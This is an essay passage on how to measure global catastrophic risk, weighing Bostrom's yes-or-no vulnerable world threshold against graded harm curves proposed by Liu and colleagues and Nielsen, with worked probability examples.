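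If this germ escaped, it would kill 249 million people. In a world with more crowded cities and failing hospitals, the same germ might infect 90 per cent of people and kill 20 per cent of those infected, or 1.49 billion. That death toll would cross Bostrom's severity threshold. The germ would be more dangerous in that world, much as fire is more dangerous in Nielsen's world of magnesium sand.

A technology can also reduce one danger and increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It might also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear forces that were previously safe from attack. Calling such a technology gray would be correct but not very informative. The formula at least draws attention to the particular dangers and who is exposed.

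The scheme has had some influence on policy work. According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of possible crises, a 2023 report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looked for hazards that could become global catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

But Liu and colleagues still keep a line, because they mostly accept Bostrom's earlier definition of an existential outcome. They object that researchers study too few of the ways it could come about. Multiplying the three factors also produces a single number, which doesn't distinguish a small disaster that is certain from a large one that is unlikely.

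### What would be lost without the line?

G(s) would put asbestos, pandemics and nuclear war on one scale, but nobody knows what it is. Small disasters are common enough to study, while estimates for the largest require guesswork. Suppose everyone agreed that there was a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that killed at least a million people. If larger disasters became rarer at the rate Corral found for epidemics, with an exponent of 0.34, the chance of one that killed at least 1.245 billion would be about 0.9 per cent. With an exponent of 1, as in the studies of wars, it would be 0.008 per cent, less than a hundredth as much.

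Bostrom's version has the same problem, because it needs information about the same part of the curve. But it can be easier to settle in extreme cases. We don't need a precise curve to see that civilization would be in terrible trouble if anyone could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink. A yes-or-no hypothesis works well when the answer is that obvious, as Bostrom designed it to be in his examples.

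The curve also needs a common unit of harm. Deaths are easy to count, but a full version would have to include poverty, injury and the loss of freedom. Bostrom's "at least as bad as" raises the same difficulty only for outcomes near his line, whereas a full curve would require comparing different kinds of harm at every size.

Another drawback of the curve is that it doesn't mark where drastic measures become reasonable, as Bostrom's line does, even if his number is debatable. People would have to justify each measure by comparing the harm it would prevent with its downsides. Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax", somewhat like a carbon tax, which could rise with the harm a system was likely to do. Drastic measures are harder to adjust in this way. Countries can't set up a world government in small increments, so at some point they would still have to decide whether to have one.

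The line also keeps Bostrom's recommendations fairly narrow. He says his argument supports the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle potentially devastating disputes between states. It doesn't require the ability to make states cooperate on "a host of other issues". An argument that counted every harm would lose this restriction, which matters to anyone who worries about governments misusing the argument.

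### Is Bostrom's argument already graded?

Bostrom says the strength of his reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If that probability doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the reason becomes about twice as strong.

Bostrom's argument therefore allows for any degree of confidence that the world is vulnerable, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the world would be if it weren't.

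Suppose two researchers both think the hypothesis has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is, devastation is 96 per cent likely by default. One thinks the world is otherwise perfectly safe, so she puts the overall chance of devastation at 19.2 per cent. The other thinks devastation is still 50 per cent likely if the hypothesis is false, which gives an overall chance of 59.2 per cent. Bostrom's rule gives them equally strong reasons to support stronger governance, although the second researcher thinks devastation is about three times as likely.

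The rule would be exactly right if every possible world were either safe or nearly certain to suffer devastation, if all devastation were equally bad, and if governance worked equally well against all of it. It is a reasonable approximation if most of the danger comes from technologies like easy nukes, but a poor one if most of it comes from gambles with a 10 or 50 per cent chance of disaster, or from technologies that kill hundreds of millions of people.

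Bostrom's word "roughly" allows for a better rule, in which the reason for stronger governance is proportional to the expected harm it would prevent. If harm is measured in deaths, this is the area under the default curve minus the area under the curve with stronger governance, averaged over everything people are unsure about. The second curve would have to include any harm the new institutions caused. For example, a world government might make pandemics less deadly but mass killing by the state more likely.
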